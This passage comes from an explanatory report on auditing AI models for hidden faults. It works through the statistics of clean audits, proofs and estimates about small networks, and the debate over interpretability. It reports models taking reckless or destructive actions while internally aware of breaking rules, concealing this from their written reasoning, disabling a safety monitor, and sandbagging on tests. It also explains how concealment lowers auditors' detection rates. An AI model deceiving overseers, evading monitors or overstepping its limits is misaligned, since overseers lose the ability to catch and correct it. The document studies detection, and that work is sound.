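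Anthropic uses the models' internals in these audits. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares models' internal activity, and the card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers interpretability work that followed up signs of deception. When Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware it was breaking the rules. *Section 4a* reports similar signs of concealment in Mythos Preview, sometimes when the model's written reasoning contained no hint of it.

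In these cases the auditors already had a suspicious transcript and wanted to know what had caused it. This is much less work than searching a whole model for an unknown fault, and is closer to what reverse engineers do when they start from an error message. A person or an automated audit still has to find the transcript first.

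## What can an audit conclude from a limited number of hours?

An auditor who finds a transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor, as Bowman did in the two-hour game, can report that this fault exists. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. It might support the claim that the model lacks one named fault, such as sandbagging on hacking tests, or the much broader claim that it has no serious fault.

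| Claim | What supports it | What extra hours add |
|---|---|---|
| This fault exists | One good example that other people can check | Nothing, once someone has found it |
| This named fault is absent | A search with a known chance of catching the fault | A better chance of catching it |
| No serious fault exists | Such a search for every serious fault, including ones nobody has thought of | Cover for more faults, with no clear end |

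### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Suppose a model has a fault, and each hour of searching has a 5% chance of exposing it. An auditor who searches until the fault appears will take 20 hours on average. But an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching it must be prepared to search for 59 hours, or 90 hours for a 99% chance. If the model doesn't have the fault, the search always takes the full 59 or 90 hours.

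These figures are optimistic because they assume that each hour is as likely to reveal a fault as the last. An auditor with an unsuitable method could search forever without finding one, like the team that spent over 70 hours chatting with Marks and colleagues' model. One example also isn't always enough to show that a fault exists. Sandbagging appears as a pattern across many test scores, and the auditors at the AI Security Institute saw such patterns in harmless models.

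Auditors can also read a random sample of a model's conversations from ordinary use. If they read 2,100 and none shows the fault, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 700. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still show the fault in about 1,400 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require reading 3 million conversations, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. A machine could do the reading, but the result would then depend on what it misses.

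Another way to argue that a model has no serious fault would be to list all its features and show that none of them represents deception. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant expects that such a list would have to meet a standard of about 99.9% to give confidence that a model is safe. The dialogue explains that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance on the usual measure, how well a model predicts text. An explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that GPT-2 also had, which are not the ones that raise safety concerns.

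The participants disagree about how much this matters. One replies that the important differences between two models may lie in a few places, which researchers could study directly. But this participant's best example, an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2, accounts for 77% of what the head contributes, or 30 to 40% under a stricter test.

Cryptography also limits what inspection can guarantee, because under standard assumptions some faults can be hidden so well that no practical test will reveal them.

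### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a named fault after an audit has found nothing:

P(fault | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance, before the audit, that the model has the fault. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the audit finds the fault if it is there. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the audit reports the fault in a model that doesn't have it. The assumed values are 10% for p, 80% for d and 10% for f.

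Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault. The audit catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 models without the fault and clears the other 810. Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 have the fault, so a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 2.4%.

Now suppose the faulty models conceal what they do, and this halves the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of the fault after a clean result | Chance of the fault after an alarm |
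|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a detection rate of 40%, a clean result leaves nearly three times as much risk as it does with a rate of 80%. At 10%, the audit flags faulty and harmless models equally often, so its result provides no information, however many hours it took. The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially put the chance of a fault at 50% would still put it at 18% after a clean audit with the 80% detection rate.

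More audits can make up for concealment. With a 40% detection rate, it takes four clean audits in a row to get the risk below 2.4%. But about a third of harmless models would fail at least one of the four, and somebody would have to investigate those false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the audits are independent. Four teams with the same tools and the same wrong idea would all miss the same fault.

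False alarms become a bigger problem when auditors want to claim that no serious fault exists. Suppose they list 20 possible faults, each with a 1% chance of being present, and search for each one with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Before the audit, there is an 18% chance that the model has at least one of them. If all 20 searches come back clean, the chance falls to 4.4%. But only 12% of models with none of these faults would get 20 clean results. The audit also doesn't change the probability of faults that aren't on the list.

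All these rates are assumptions, and auditing games have so far provided poor estimates to replace them. AuditBench has no harmless models, and the games that did include harmless models had only five models each. Nobody knows how well the results from AuditBench or those games apply to a fault that arose by accident.

### What software certificates claim

Companies that sell assurance about software usually avoid the problem by narrowing what they claim. In a penetration test, for example, specialists try to break into a system for an agreed number of days. They report the flaws they found within an agreed scope, but don't promise that there are no others.

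Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the maker writes a document that sets out which threats the product should resist and how. A licensed laboratory then checks a particular version of the product against that document, so the certificate doesn't cover threats the document leaves out. The scheme has seven standard levels of assurance. At a higher level, the laboratory examines more evidence more rigorously, but the product isn't necessarily more secure.

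Mathematical proof is the kind of assurance that takes the most labour. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the C code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. At 1,800 hours a year, that is roughly four hours a line, whereas the experts in Basque and colleagues' study got through 400 lines in one hour. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

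The team had the source code and had designed seL4 with the proof in mind. Someone trying to prove a language model is safe has neither advantage. They also lack a specification, because nobody can yet define "doesn't deceive people" in terms of a network's inputs and outputs.

### Proofs about small networks

A network does have a specification if its task is simple enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove, with as little computation as possible, that a network's accuracy was at least some figure b.

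Running the network on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible with longer lists or larger models. A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

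They used this explanation to skip cases. For example, they proved that if a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related lists with more variety. They tried 102 ways to construct a proof, four of which appear below.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
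| Relies on the explanation to skip most of those too | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and on average they were right 99.9% of the time. The guarantee falls because the explanation is slightly inaccurate, and a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. When the explanation fitted a network more closely, the guarantee was better for the same amount of computation. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows for mistakes on almost 790,000 lists.

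Assuming the worst gets more costly with depth. If ε is the largest possible error after a given layer, then

ε (this layer) ≤ K × ε (layer before) + r

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and r is the new error it adds. If K is 2 and r is 1, the limit after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up a key obstacle. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel, which would leave nothing for a shorter proof to use.

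The second obstacle is labour. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), people had to write proofs by hand for each model and task, and this was the main bottleneck. A better explanation of a network improves the proofs, but people still have to write them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation of networks trained on an algebraic task led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds.

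*Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes many layers with a single set of features. Once somebody works out the procedure, it should apply to any model with a crosscoder. On a model with 33 million parameters, the guarantee for a single layer was informative, but the errors were too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole model.

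Other researchers have tried to prove that an explanation matches a network, without proving that the network performs well. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in small image recognisers. The usual automatic search, which checks only that the circuit agrees with the network on sample images, took less than a third of a second. But when the images could change slightly, the agreement held in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the set of images. Requiring a proof of agreement across all those small changes raised this to 100%, with circuits of similar size, but the search then took 3 to 50 minutes. The method takes little human time, but it can't yet handle the most advanced models.

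Results on language models so far are mostly cautionary. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe an auditor who blocks a request because the active features concern cultivating a pathogen. After a small rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. In one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive such changes. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't conclude that a model has no dangerous intention just because one feature is inactive on one version of a prompt.

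### Estimates in place of proofs

An estimate that is usually close takes less work than a proof, but lacks a proof's certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, studies ways to calculate such estimates from a network's weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output over all inputs. The method works from the first layer to the last, approximating the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of running the network on random inputs.

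The advantage grew as the event became rarer. This would help an auditor, because ruling out one-in-a-million failures by sampling takes millions of samples. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. A trained network has structure that such a calculation would have to account for.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to estimate a network's accuracy from an understanding of how it works. The simplest network has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. A handful of calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next one it had seriously studied had 432 parameters and was trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC could explain some of that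 network's neurons but could not use those explanations to estimate its accuracy well.

ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter than most, and an auditor seldom needs to meet it. It still gives some idea of how far researchers are from a complete account of a model with billions of parameters.

### Should auditors rely on interpretability?

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for developing an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems in a model. His main argument is that a deceptive model would try to look harmless, so testing its behaviour is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In terms of Bayes' rule, concealment lowers the detection rate of black-box tests, and a scan might avoid that loss.

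Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan working within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also admitted that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts a model probably contains.

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that safety strategy should assume that this research won't succeed. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation simple enough for a person to understand must omit almost everything. They argue that such explanations lose the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

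They also cite earlier results in the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months of intensive work to find parts involved in one task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

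Google DeepMind changed course in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott say in one place that it gave lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, and in another that it gave lower priority to SAEs in particular. They say the company did this because SAEs had been disappointing. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google DeepMind didn't abandon the method, however, and released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 collection of SAEs later that year.

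The argument about unusual cases is a strong objection to using interpretability to show that a model has no serious fault. It is a much weaker objection to using interpretability to find one, because an auditor can learn something important from one feature without explaining the millions of others. The 90-minute success in Marks and colleagues' game is an example, although that auditor also had the training data.

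Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without breaking them down into circuits. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. It may well take less work, but it doesn't provide coverage either. In the sandbagging game, probes that read such patterns also reacted to harmless habits.

Amodei's argument about deception has mixed support from the audits so far. Mythos Preview's internals did reveal concealment, but in AuditBench white-box tools did not help on the models with the stronger training against confession, where a scan should have been most useful. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post replying to Amodei, disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, which its author used to believe. A correction to the post acknowledges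 that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception.

Amodei still says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on interpretability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists "how well we can look inside it" alongside careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back. The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limit the speed of AI development.

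Both this essay and the one before it, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), also call for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could spend far longer on a model than the 10 business days METR had with Opus 5.5, and could examine how the company trains it. They would still need to know how often their methods miss a fault to judge how much confidence a clean result justifies.
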